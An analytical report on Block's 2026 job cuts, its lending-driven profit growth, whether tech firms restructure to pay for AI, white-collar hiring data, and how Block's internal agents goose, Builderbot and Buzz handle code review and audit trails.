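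Block's adjusted operating costs were $2.32 billion in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than the $2.30 billion it spent in the last quarter before it cut 40% of its staff. Savings on salaries therefore do not appear to explain why profit has grown much faster than gross profit.

In the third quarter, Block's gross profit was $578 million higher than a year earlier. Its losses on transactions and loans rose by $238 million to $602 million, which reduced the gain to $340 million. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million, so Block's other adjusted costs together must have fallen by about $100 million, or 6%. That decrease accounts for a little under a quarter of the rise in adjusted operating income, and growth in gross profit, after the higher losses, accounts for the rest.

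This calculation understates what the cuts saved. Block's adjusted operating costs had risen by 25% between the first and last quarters of 2025, and would presumably have kept rising without the cuts. Savings on pay also helped to cover marketing costs, which were growing by about a fifth a year. But the calculation does show that removing 4,000 salaries doesn't by itself explain why Block's profit nearly doubled. Savings of $100 million a quarter would cover the $495 million cost of the restructuring in about five quarters, or sooner if costs would otherwise have risen.

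The adjusted figure leaves out restructuring and legal charges, which came to $852 million in the first quarter, when Block made an operating loss of $172 million. In the second quarter it set aside more money for legal cases, and its unadjusted operating income was $447 million, $37 million less than a year earlier. Another $435 million of charges followed in the third quarter, most of them legal, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). The charges total about $1.65 billion over the three quarters, and less than a third of that is for restructuring. It would be unfair to count the rest as a cost of the job cuts, but a description of 2026 as a year of record profit should mention these charges.

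### Why lending makes it hard to credit AI

Most of Block's recent growth comes from lending money through Cash App. Its main loan product is Borrow, which offers small, short-term loans, often to people waiting for their next pay. Block lent more than three times as much through Borrow in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, and 175% more in the first quarter of 2026. It also offers Afterpay Post-Purchase, which lets customers pay in instalments for something they have already bought.

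Block reports most of its loan income under the heading Financial Solutions, along with fees for services such as instant deposits. Gross profit under this heading rose by $436 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $387 million in the second, which was 70% and 62% of the whole company's gross profit growth. Growth in Financial Solutions sped up well before the cuts, from 20% in the second quarter of 2025 to 34%, 51% and 55% in the next three quarters. It then fell to 43% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter with the smaller staff.

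Lending can grow this fast without any change in staff productivity. Block lent to more people, including groups it hadn't lent to before, and lent more to each of them. This takes more capital than labour. Block put $1.8 billion into expanding its loans in the year to June 2026, but once the software works, approving a million loans instead of half a million takes few extra staff.

Loans also inflate gross profit, and therefore gross profit per employee, because Block counts loan losses as an operating cost instead of subtracting them from gross profit. Suppose Cash App lends $100 to each of 100 people and charges each of them $5, earning $500 in fees. If three people never repay, it loses $300 and is only $200 better off, but its gross profit still includes nearly all of the $500. Subtracting losses on transactions and loans from gross profit reduces its third-quarter growth from 22% to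 about 15%.

Those losses grew by 66% in the third quarter, faster than the 40% growth in new lending. In the first half of the year, Block had attributed the rise in its losses mainly to growth in loan volume, and said that loss rates on Borrow remained healthy. New customers repay less reliably than established ones. In the spring, Block was losing 3.16% on Borrow loans to customers in their first six months and 2.67% on loans to those who had been borrowing for over a year. Ahuja told Shaju and Srivastava in November that repayment on Borrow was strong. If that changes, part of the profit that investors now associate with AI will turn out to have come from taking risks on consumer credit.

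Lending looks like the largest of several causes of the rise in adjusted operating income, so 24/7 Wall St. goes too far in attributing the rise "almost entirely" to it. Square's gross profit rose by about $142 million in the third quarter and Cash App's by $446 million. Part of Cash App's increase came from card payments, and losses on transactions and loans rose by more than half as much as Cash App's gross profit did. Lower operating costs contributed another $100 million.

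Block says its lending is itself a product of AI. It calls risk and lending its "first intelligence layer", because software decides whom to lend to using data on what people earn and spend. This is true, but Block has used such machine learning for over fifteen years, including all the years in which gross profit per employee stayed flat. When Dorsey gave AI as his reason for the cuts, he meant language models and agents. These may well have helped with lending too. Ahuja gave Estrada the example of building a credit risk model in a fraction of the quarter it used to take. But that saves a few engineers some weeks, while lending has grown by billions of dollars. Block also didn't expect to earn any revenue directly from its AI tools until the fourth quarter of 2026.

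Square's growth is also hard to credit to AI. Its US payments grew 10% in the second quarter, their fastest pace in three years, which Block attributes to winning and keeping more sellers and to higher sales at existing ones. Block was expanding its field sales team, which visits shops and restaurants in person, in the same quarter that it dismissed 4,000 other employees. Ahuja had told Estrada that Block had no fixed limit on headcount and would keep hiring in sales and AI-focused engineering.

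### The AI bill

Block doesn't publish how much it spends on AI, a figure that would help to judge whether it reorganised to justify that spending. Its operating costs include the usage charges for running AI models, probably mostly under product development, where it also records its spending on software and cloud computing.

Block's software and cloud costs rose early in 2026 after falling in late 2025, which is the closest its accounts come to showing the cost of AI. In the last quarter of 2025, product development costs fell 8% from a year earlier, which the company attributed to lower spending on software and cloud computing. In the next quarter, leaving out restructuring, they fell 9%, this time because of lower spending on staff, "partially offset by higher software and cloud costs". More use of AI would explain the change, but so would a new contract with a cloud provider.

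This order of events fits poorly with Fortune's headline. Block's spending on software and cloud computing was falling before February and began to rise in the quarter of the cuts. If a growing AI bill had pushed Block into cutting jobs, that spending should have been rising earlier. Savings elsewhere could have hidden a sharp increase in AI charges, but the increase can't have been large enough to stop the total from falling. Block could still have cut jobs to free up money for AI spending it expected. In February it listed "agentic AI infrastructure" first among its planned investments.

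Ahuja came closest to saying this in March, with her remark about reinvesting productivity gains in AI. She presented the gains as inevitable and thought it better for a finance chief to act slightly early. So far the accounts are consistent with the order she described, in which savings come before reinvestment. Product development cost Block $75 million less in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, even with whatever it had added for AI, so AI can have absorbed only part of the savings. But these costs rose by $27 million between the second and third quarters, which could be due to new engineers, more tokens or both.

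Block always intended a large part of its gains for shareholders. In February, it forecast that gross profit would rise by $1.84 billion in 2026 and adjusted operating income by $1.12 billion, so 61 cents of every extra dollar of gross profit would become adjusted operating income. The other 39 cents had to cover unpaid loans and marketing as well as AI. In the first quarter, Block spent $636 million buying back its shares, about as much as it now spends on product development in a quarter. Its 2027 forecast is similar, with gross profit rising by about $1.9 billion and adjusted operating income by a little over $1 billion.

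## Whether companies are reorganising to pay for AI

Block's accounts don't show that rising AI costs forced it to cut jobs. But Fortune's headline was about tech companies in general, and AI spending could lead a company to reorganise in several ways. A company that builds data centres might cut its payroll to free cash for them. A company that uses agents might dismiss people because the agents do their work. Or a company might buy AI tools, find that they make little difference to its old way of working, and rearrange its teams to get more out of them. This last case is closest to the ordinary meaning of "to justify AI spending", and it needn't involve job cuts.

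### Where the $730 billion comes from

Rogelberg's total of over $730 billion, taken from Reuters, fits the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which changed considerably during the year. In early February they came to about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026), and each company expected to roughly match or exceed its combined spending of the previous three years. In May, BNN Bloomberg's version of the Reuters report raised its total from about $600 billion to over $700 billion. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a total of $745 billion at the end of July. At the end of October the forecasts came to at most $740 billion, as EconoTimes reported, and Meta had just raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

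The Decoder's *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, says that the four companies' spending of $725 billion would be 77% more than last year's $410 billion. But the company figures in its table add up to only $360 billion for 2025, which would mean that spending is doubling. The companies are therefore finding between $315 billion and $365 billion more than last year, depending on which 2025 figure is used.

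### Cutting payroll to fund data centres

Some of the companies that build data centres now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. In the quarter to September, Amazon generated $42.4 billion from its operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it generated in the same quarter.

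Tech companies have borrowed to cover the difference. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* puts the sector's borrowing at around $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from almost nothing in 2024, and reports that Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027. Other totals differ because they count different things. In July, Fortune (2026) reported S&P Global's count of $225 billion in bonds from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and related firms such as Nvidia. Moltzen gives over $680 billion of debt for the build-out by October. He adds that the Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion in leases and guarantees that don't appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets.

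Such lists include some borrowing that isn't for AI. The Reuters report, for example, includes $25 billion that Salesforce, a business software company, borrowed to help buy back its own shares, and about $11 billion that the phone company Verizon sought towards buying an internet provider.

Job cuts could not have closed these gaps, because payroll is too small to pay for construction on this scale. Amazon's shortfall for the quarter was $34.9 billion. If an office employee costs $200,000 a year, or $50,000 a quarter, Amazon would have had to cut about 700,000 office employees to cover it, far more than it has.

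It is large enough to pay the interest, though. In March Amazon was looking to raise about $37 billion in a single bond sale, according to CTV News's version of the same Reuters report. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, that would cost $1.85 billion a year, equal to the pay of 9,250 employees earning $200,000 each. Taking on that much debt would give a finance chief a clear reason to consider job cuts.

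Accounting rules add to the pressure. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them, so buying $60 billion of chips that last six years lowers its profit by $10 billion a year. Cutting jobs raises profit almost immediately, apart from severance. Executives who expect several years of these charges may therefore cut jobs to protect profits even when they can borrow easily.

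This makes the motive plausible at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but it isn't evidence that any of them acted on it. Reuters described Meta as facing significant cost pressure from its AI investments and reported that it was responding by seeking up to $30 billion from bond investors. Payroll savings would matter more if lenders became reluctant. The investment firm Bridgewater warned in February that the AI boom had entered a "more dangerous phase", partly because of its growing reliance on outside capital.

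Ahuja's March remark about reinvesting productivity gains is the closest any of the four panellists came to describing a trade of salaries for AI, and Block builds no data centres on anything like this scale. Companies that mainly rent AI spend much less on it, and payroll savings could easily cover the bill. But these companies can also reduce the bill directly by using less AI.

### Replacing staff with AI

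Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that has replaced its managers with player-coaches, laid off 14% of its staff in the spring. In a headline on 5 May, Fortune attributed the cut to AI and said the company had turned its org chart "upside down".

Restructuring management could produce a cut about the size of Coinbase's 14% without AI doing anyone's work. For example, widening each manager's team from six people to 15 removes about a tenth of a company's staff. If Coinbase made a change like that, AI could account for only a small part of its cut at most. Block's 40% cut is much too large to explain this way.

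Dorsey and Botha would object that removing managers is itself AI replacing staff, because AI now passes on the information that managers used to carry. That may be true at Coinbase, but companies were removing layers of management long before they had language models, and a player-coach saves money under either explanation because one salary pays for both a manager and an engineer. Coinbase also earns much of its income from cryptocurrency trading, which rises and falls sharply, so it could need to cut costs for reasons unrelated to AI.

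If AI has replaced people, a company should be able to keep up its output without them, the dismissals should be concentrated where it uses AI most, and it shouldn't need to hire for the same work a year later. Ahuja's account of where Block's cuts fell meets the second condition. For most companies that cite AI, outsiders learn the number of jobs cut and the stated reason on the day of the announcement, and they can't learn much about the work from either.

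When a company replaces workers with AI, it dismisses them because the software can do their work, not to pay for the software, as the headline suggests. It would have even more reason to dismiss them if the software were free. The savings can still justify the AI spending afterwards.

### Getting a return from tools already bought

Synopsys's AI bill rose faster than the company was comfortable with. Its finance chief, Shelagh Glaser, told the Santa Barbara panel that the cost "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't". She compared employees' use of AI to snacks in the break room, presumably because people use more of something when they don't have to pay for it. Estrada reports that Synopsys had to decide who gets premium versions of the tools and who uses internal models. The company built its own metering system when some suppliers offered no way to measure usage.

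None of these steps requires a new org chart. A company that can ration its AI tools doesn't have to dismiss people to afford them, so Glaser's remarks are evidence against the simplest reading of the headline, though they come from the same panel. They do support a weaker reading, that finance chiefs now expect AI spending to produce a worthwhile return. Glaser wants to judge that return by what Synopsys's customers achieve as well as by the products the company releases.

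Heather Zorn said that Amazon measures the return on AI in stages, looking first at adoption (whether employees use the tools at all), then at engagement, and then at efficiency outcomes such as time saved. She ranked revenue growth above all of these, calling it "the ultimate KPI" (key performance indicator).

Each of these measures has a weakness. Adoption and engagement rise when people use more AI, so an employee who runs an agent all day to no purpose would score well on both while adding to the bill. Time saved is closer to a benefit, but the company pays the same salary whether or not anyone uses that time. Companies ultimately want revenue, but it has many causes, and Amazon's also includes money from selling AI services to others.

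Revenue is hard to interpret, as figures from the payments company Stripe show. Sign-ups by new customers rose 50% in a year, and the typical business that joined in 2026 earned 50% more than one that joined in 2025 had at the same stage. Stripe's founders take this as a sign that AI is transforming the economy. Estrada (2026) points out in *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?* that the figures don't establish how much of the improvement AI caused.

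#### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose an accountancy firm employs ten bookkeepers, each of whom costs it $57,600 a year. They work 40 hours a week for 48 weeks, so an hour of their time costs $30. An AI tool saves each of them five hours a week on invoices, but they spend one of those hours checking its work, which leaves four. Suppose also that they put half of the remaining time into work as valuable as their old work, and lose the other half in longer breaks and slower afternoons. The tool is then worth

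4 hours × 48 weeks × $30 × ½ = $2,880 a year for each bookkeeper

If usage costs less than that, about $12 per working day, the tool pays for itself. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, including an engineer who costs $240,000 a year.

| Worker | Cost of an hour | Hours saved a week, after checking | Share of saved time put to use | Highest usage cost worth paying, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
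| Bookkeeper | $30 | 4 | half | $2,880 |
| Bookkeeper | $30 | 4 | all | $5,760 |
| Engineer | $125 | 1 | half | $3,000 |
| Engineer | $125 | 4 | half | $12,000 |

A premium tool that costs $5,000 a year is well worth the price for an engineer who saves four hours a week with it, but not for one who saves only an hour. Rationing therefore makes sense at a company like Synopsys, but the company first needs to measure how much time the tool saves each engineer.

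How much of the saved time people use depends partly on how the firm organises its work. The ten bookkeepers save 40 hours a week between them, which equals one full-time job spread across ten people. To make money from those hours, a manager has to redistribute the clients so that nine people can serve them all, or bring in about 11% more clients for the ten to serve. At a usage cost of $5,000, the firm loses $2,120 a year on each bookkeeper if they use half of the saved time and gains $760 if they use all of it, so a reorganisation that raises the share from half to all makes the tool profitable.

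This is the strongest argument for Fortune's headline. A company may need to change its structure for its AI spending to make sense. It doesn't necessarily have to cut jobs, since extra clients could also justify the spending if it could find them. It could also cancel the tool, so it is under little pressure to rescue a bad purchase unless it has signed a long contract or its chief executive has promised investors a transformation.

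Cloudflare may be an example of reorganising for growth. Michelle Zatlyn said that its employees now have software that lets them become "builders", and that the best builders come from unexpected places. The company wants all of its roughly 5,000 people to build things, whatever their department. After one finance director used agents extensively, Cloudflare's finance chief put that person in charge of the finance team's move to AI. Cloudflare also committed to hiring more than 1,000 interns in 2026, which suggests that its main aim is not to cut salaries to pay for AI.

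#### How many companies see a return

In a McKinsey survey that Estrada cites, only about 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed positively to their organisation's earnings, and most of those reported small gains. These are executives' own estimates, and as the bookkeepers show, a tool can save a lot of time before it raises earnings. McKinsey concludes that the next phase depends on how leaders rethink their operations and ways of working, which is plausible, but the firm sells advice on doing this.

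Low returns can lead companies to reorganise, because they have paid for AI that isn't yet working. But low returns also count against the idea that AI has already replaced large numbers of staff. If agents had taken over a tenth of the work at most companies that use them, far more than 37% should have noticed an effect on their earnings.

### What the hiring data show

The broadest evidence on jobs comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the summary in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million, or 4.5%, below the trend.

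White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the decline to employers hiring fewer white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

Block and Coinbase are therefore unusual. If most companies that wanted to save on salaries had done what Block did, the shortfall would have come from layoffs. But companies can also free money for AI by not replacing people who resign, which requires no severance pay or announcement. The lack of layoffs is evidence against a wave of sudden restructurings, but much weaker evidence against a gradual shift of money from salaries to AI.

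If each of the 1.5 million missing jobs would have cost an employer $100,000 a year, together they would have cost $150 billion a year. That is about a fifth of what the four largest spenders on data centres plan to invest in 2026, and most of those jobs would have been at other companies.

AI can hardly have caused the early part of the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and companies had scarcely begun to use agents. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and companies reversing their pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

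A comparison between industries is more informative, because interest rates affect the whole economy. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share barely changed. One would expect this if AI were taking over routine work that beginners used to do.

This evidence isn't conclusive. The industries that use AI most, such as software, probably also hired most heavily during the pandemic, and the researchers measure the drop from an average that includes that hiring. A smaller share of entry-level postings can also mean that employers have changed the jobs. Fortune (2026), reporting on a study by the consultancy PwC, concluded that AI was turning entry-level jobs into ones that entry-level workers can't get.

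Researchers can also look for an effect among recent graduates, who were not hired during the pandemic and have no jobs to lose. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines graduates' outcomes by college major. Among those whose majors are most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

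That is a large effect for people at the start of their careers. But a software company that hired too many programmers in 2021 will hire fewer computer science graduates in 2026, whether or not it uses AI. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) judges that new research on majors and earnings strengthens the evidence that AI plays a part, but that the correction in tech hiring remains another possible cause.

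Interest rates and AI may not be entirely separate explanations either. Some analysts blame AI borrowing for part of this year's rise in US interest rates, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If they are right, borrowing to build data centres may be discouraging hiring even at companies that have never bought an AI tool. This can't explain a decline that began in 2023, but it could be adding to it now, and researchers who treated interest rates and AI as rival causes would miss this effect.

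#### Why totals don't reveal motives

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, leave 100 posts unfilled and spend $5 million more on AI. At one, agents took over the work of the 100. At the other, the AI bill came in $5 million over budget and the finance chief stopped hiring to cover it. Employment and spending data would be identical for both companies, and their press releases might be too.

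Counts of layoffs by stated reason don't solve this. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, sorts announced job cuts by the reasons employers give. Such a count would naturally put all of Block's 4,000 or so cuts under AI, although Dorsey admitted the next day that Block had over-hired. It would also leave out posts that companies quietly left unfilled. These counts measure how often employers cite AI, which can rise because AI is replacing more people or because it has become a more acceptable reason to give.

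Telling the two companies apart would require knowing what happened inside them and in what order. If the AI bill rose first and a hiring freeze followed while work piled up, cost was probably the reason. If agents were already handling the work before the posts became vacant, replacement is more likely. Budgets and internal messages would show this, but companies rarely publish either.

### Whether AI is an excuse

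Critics accuse companies of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Companies have an incentive to do this, since AI sounds better to investors than weak sales or past over-hiring.

Oxford Economics raised this suspicion about some companies in January, but it didn't establish how many of the cuts attributed to AI had other causes. The McKinsey survey supports the suspicion indirectly. If most companies can't yet see an effect of AI on their earnings, some of those that cite it as the reason for job cuts must be citing gains they only hope for. The timing of the decline in white-collar jobs also supports the critics, because it shows that companies had ordinary reasons to employ fewer office workers before AI became another reason.

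However, the changes in entry-level hiring are concentrated in industries that use AI widely, and the graduates most exposed to AI have done worse. Executives looking for an excuse couldn't easily create that pattern with misleading press releases. Hiring also slowed largely without announcements, so the companies responsible weren't using AI or anything else as an excuse. These findings make it hard to believe that AI has no effect on jobs, but they are weaker evidence about any particular layoff, which is what the charge is about.

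People with money in AI disagree about whether it will replace workers. Executives at companies that sell agents, such as Block, gain if other companies believe that agents can replace staff. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, called the "AI Job Apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" in the title of an essay that Hill cites. The firm has an interest in calming the public, since fear of unemployment could lead to regulation.

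Some companies probably fit neither account, because they cut jobs for work they expect AI to do soon. Dorsey wanted to act before he had to, and Ahuja preferred to be slightly early. Executives who make such cuts believe the reason they give, so AI isn't an excuse, but it hasn't replaced the workers yet either, and the remaining staff have to do the extra work until the software improves. The company will look far-sighted if that happens quickly enough, but otherwise it will have to hire again for the jobs it cut, as it would if AI had been an excuse for dismissing people it needed.

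## How AI agents work inside Block

Dorsey cut about 4,000 jobs, saying a smaller team could do more with Block's own AI tools. Goose is Block's agent, and Builderbot runs many agents on the company's code. Buzz is a chat workspace that agents join alongside people, and Builderlab is the commercial version for other companies.

### Goose

Goose is software that connects a language model to an employee's computer. The employee describes a task, and goose sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or drafting an email. Goose carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

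If a sequence works well, the employee can save it as a "recipe" for colleagues, Block's chief technology officer, Dhanji Prasanna, said in a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*. An accountant who has used goose to reconcile one month's card fees could pass the recipe to whoever does the job next month. In a March post, Block (2026) said that its engineers and its finance, legal and design teams all use goose.

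Block built goose in early 2024 to work with any company's models because "betting on a single lab means inheriting its ceiling", according to a company statement quoted by Pulse 2.0. Ahuja told Fortune in March 2026 that goose had been in production inside Block for about 18 months. Block released the code to the public in January 2025 (Schwartz, *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose*, 2025). It has since given goose to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Block joined the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Block's competitors can use goose for free, so any advantage Block has over them must come from how thoroughly it has built agents into its own systems and habits.

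In a post of 19 January, five weeks before it announced the job cuts, Block (2026) reported that about 95% of its engineers regularly used AI. The largest group ran one agent at a time, and the next largest ran three to five. A small group was building software to coordinate many more. Block also described engineers preparing their code for agents by adding a file of instructions on how to build and test it, then turning on automated AI review and agents that fix failed tests. So when Dorsey said that a much smaller team could do more, he was relying partly on software that Block hadn't finished.

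### One code change, from request to merge

Block announced the coordinating software in June under the name Builderbot. Most coding tools work well in a single repository, the store of code for one project, but Block (2026) said none could work across all of its code, which runs to hundreds of millions of lines and hundreds of services. Builderbot is built on goose and coordinates several agents across all of that code.

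Suppose the furniture shop types delivery dates into its Square terminal, but they don't appear on customers' receipts. Someone at Square tags Builderbot in the chat program Slack and describes the problem in a sentence or two. (Builderbot can also pick up requests from Linear and Jira, programs that engineers use to list tasks.) Builderbot finds the code that prints receipts and uses the Slack thread to plan a change, so the team can watch and redirect it. An engineer might point out that tax rules determine part of the receipt's layout.

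Builderbot then creates a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes don't affect the main code, and writes the change there. It opens a pull request, a formal proposal to add the change to the main code. Automated tests run on the proposal, and if one fails, Builderbot revises its work. Builderbot also reviews proposed changes and, according to ZenML, checks each one against the architecture and security requirements of the whole system, and steers the change itself instead of sending a person a report and waiting. Finally, a person decides whether to merge the change into the main code.

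People at Block make the request, can step in while the agents work, and give the final approval. Ahuja said that about 15% of changes are almost fully automated, with a human in the loop only at the end. ZenML describes these approvals as "stamps" that replace a person's initial analysis. That word could suggest a cursory review, even though the approval may be the only human check.

The quality of the review depends on how long reviewers spend on each pull request. Builderbot merges about 1,500 pull requests a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time people. At an hour each, it would take about 38 people. Block could afford either, but it didn't say in its announcement how long reviewers take.

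The AI reviewer may also tend to miss the same mistakes that the AI author makes. Suppose agents make a serious mistake in 2% of those 1,500 changes, or 30 a week. A reviewer that catches 90% of them would leave three for people to find. If it runs on the same model as the author and misses the same kinds of mistakes, it might catch only half and leave 15. Because goose works with any model, Block could reduce this risk by using one company's model to check the work of another's.

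Block says that Builderbot works only on code and system settings and has no access to customer data or payment information. This limits what it could leak, but a faulty change to the receipt code, for example, could still reach every shop that uses Square.

### What the output figures count

Block has published several of its own figures for what its agents and engineers produce. These figures measure activity, which may or may not benefit customers.

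| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% increase per engineer | September 2025 to March 2026 | Production code shipped, meaning code that Block has put into use |
| 200,000 operations a day | June 2026 | Steps that Builderbot carries out, though Block doesn't define an operation |
| 1,500 a week | June 2026 | Builderbot's pull requests that Block merged |
| About 15% | June and October 2026 | Builderbot's share of production code changes in June; changes "almost fully automated" in October |
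| 150% increase per engineer | January to mid-2026 | Number of code changes |
| 60% increase for non-engineers | January to mid-2026 | Probably also the number of code changes |

Builderbot carries out 200,000 operations a day, more than 900 for every change that Block merges. An operation is probably something small, such as reading a file or running a test. If operations are larger than that, a lot of Builderbot's work must never reach the main code.

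If 1,500 changes are 15% of the total, Block makes about 10,000 production changes a week. Ahuja gave the same percentage in October as Block had in June, so either the automated share had barely changed in four months or she was repeating the older figure. PYMNTS's *Block’s AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results* reports that by August AI had a part in nearly every change to Block's production code, which would include nearly all of the other 85%.

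The 150% increase means the average engineer made 2.5 times as many changes by midyear as in January. Builderbot's automated changes explain little of this increase. Even if Block counts all of them as the engineers' own, the midyear figure without them is still about 2.1 times January's.

The job cuts may explain more, because Block made them between the two dates. Suppose six engineers each make six changes a week and four others each make one, for an average of four. If the company dismisses those four engineers, the average rises to six, a 50% increase, though nobody is working faster. Block may well have kept the engineers who made the most changes, or the ones who used agents most.

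Total output has also risen much less than output per engineer. Block hasn't said how many engineers it dismissed, but Ahuja said the cuts fell most heavily on the groups closest to software development. If the number of engineers fell by 40%, in line with the whole company, and each remaining engineer made 2.5 times as many changes, the total rose by 50%. If the number of engineers fell by half, the total rose by 25%. Either increase would be a good result for a company that had just lost so many engineers, and would support Ahuja's claim that Block could manage with fewer.

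Changes also vary in size. An engineer can submit the receipt fix as one pull request or split it into three, and agents make splitting easy. Multiplying the 40% and 150% figures would be a mistake, because their periods overlap and the 40% figure is for code shipped, which may be a different measure from the number of changes. Ahuja's quoted remarks don't include a starting number for non-engineers, and a group that went from five changes a month to eight would have a 60% increase.

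PYMNTS also reports that Square shipped 130 features in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. This measure is closer to what customers care about, although Block decides what counts as a feature. Some of the increase may be temporary. Brad Axen, Block's head of AI capabilities, said in the Builderbot announcement that Square's engineers had taken days to ship a backlog of features that sellers had been waiting on for months. They can clear that backlog only once, so the figure for the second half of the year will be a better guide to the lasting increase.

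Block has also used hours saved as a measure, which doesn't depend on the amount of code. Prasanna told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that engineers reported saving eight to ten hours a week with goose. Hours saved are easier to compare with the cost of tokens, but they rely on the engineers' own estimates.

### Timed customer value

Ahuja seems to recognise the weakness of counting code, since she said Block is working on a measure called "timed customer value". It would link each code change to its feature, the feature to how customers use it, and that use to its value. The word "timed" suggests that Block also wants to know how soon the value arrives.

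Suppose Block's engineers merge ten code changes that let the furniture shop text customers a link to pay a deposit. In the first month, customers pay $2,000 through these links. If Block keeps 1% of each payment, it earns $20, or $2 for each code change.

This calculation can go wrong at the first step. For example, six of the ten changes might have improved the code that sends text messages, which Square also uses for receipts and appointment reminders. Block would have to judge how to divide their value between deposits and other uses, because records of customers' behaviour would not show the split.

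The last step, showing that the feature increased payments, is harder. Suppose that without the text messages, customers would have paid $1,800 of the $2,000 by card in the shop, also through Square. The feature then brought in only $200 of new payments, and Block earned $2 from it instead of $20. Square's records would include every tap on a payment link, but Block couldn't tell from them whether those customers would have paid through Square anyway. To find out, Block could offer the feature to a random half of its shops and compare their total payments with those of the other half.

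The chain leaves out some useful changes. If an engineer closes a security hole before a thief finds it, there is no new feature and no customer interaction, so the measured value is zero. With loans, the measured value also depends on when it is measured. A feature that persuades more Cash App customers to borrow looks valuable on the day they take the loans but may look worse when repayments are due.

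Despite these problems, even a rough version of the measure, checked by experiments on the larger features, would be a better guide to whether AI is worth its cost than the number of pull requests. But in October, eight months after the job cuts, Ahuja still described it as work in progress, so Block can't have used a finished version to decide on the cuts.

### Faults and missing records

The Builderbot announcement doesn't include figures on how many of its changes Block later reversed or how many caused outages. Without those figures, it is hard to know how much of the extra output is an improvement. If the share of changes that cause faults stays the same, 50% more changes will cause 50% more faults, and Block has fewer people to fix them.

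The day after the announcement, Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, criticised the idea of developing code in a Slack thread, though it didn't describe a fault at Block. It argued that when several people can steer the same agent, nobody can tell afterwards who reviewed the change. It cited a financial institution described by Brian Wald of GitLab, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. The institution's internal auditors asked about changes made by agents and couldn't find the answers in the repository. Hyrax recommends that only the person who started a task should direct the agent, while others comment.

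In Block's post *Buzz!*, an engineer who helped build the company's first Slack agent writes that it worked well but raised the question of whose credentials a shared agent should use. In a quick internal poll, "Everyone volunteered someone else." The engineer calls it "dangerous" to let agents act under people's names, and adds that agents had made individual work faster but teamwork slower, because people had to copy an agent's output into Slack and then paste their colleagues' replies back to the agent.

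This admission is significant because agents at Block gave engineers more information to pass along for a while, whereas Dorsey and Botha's theory is that AI can replace the people who do that work.

### Buzz

In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace with channels, direct messages, voice calls and code storage. Dorsey said Block built it to depend less on Slack and on GitHub, a widely used service for storing code, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026).

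Each agent in Buzz has its own identity, a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The agent signs its work with the private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key. The agent's owner, who is a person, signs an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do. If the receipts agent submits a faulty change, colleagues can see that the agent wrote it, who authorised the agent and under what conditions. With a shared Slack agent, they might have seen only the name of the employee whose password it used.

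Permissions depend partly on which channels an agent belongs to. An employee adds the receipts agent to a channel the same way they would add a new colleague. If someone steals the agent's key, the owner can cancel it without replacing their own. If Block removes the owner from the workspace, for example when they leave the company, the agent can't reconnect. Teams can change an agent's model without losing the project's permissions or history.

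Every message, code change and approval goes into one log as a signed entry. The documentation published with the code, *Buzz*, describes the audit log as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the one before. If someone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An auditor checking who approved the receipt fix could find the signed approval beside the discussion that led to it.

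This largely answers Hyrax's objection, provided that people do the work in Buzz. But a signature proves only that the holder of a key approved something, not that they read it. In one example from the documentation, an agent drafts the notes for a software release, posts them for review, and publishes them once a person has reacted with a thumbs-up. That counts as having a human in the loop, even though the person could react in about a second without reading the notes.

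Buzz also launched without finished workflow approval gates, one of the more important controls, which would make an automated process stop until someone approves the next step. The documentation lists them as unfinished. SiliconANGLE reported the same at the launch and added that Block had published no adoption figures beyond its own use. Block's engineers admit to "rough edges" and to "giant chasms" between what they have planned and what exists. Block's employees use a separate internal version, which may be further along.

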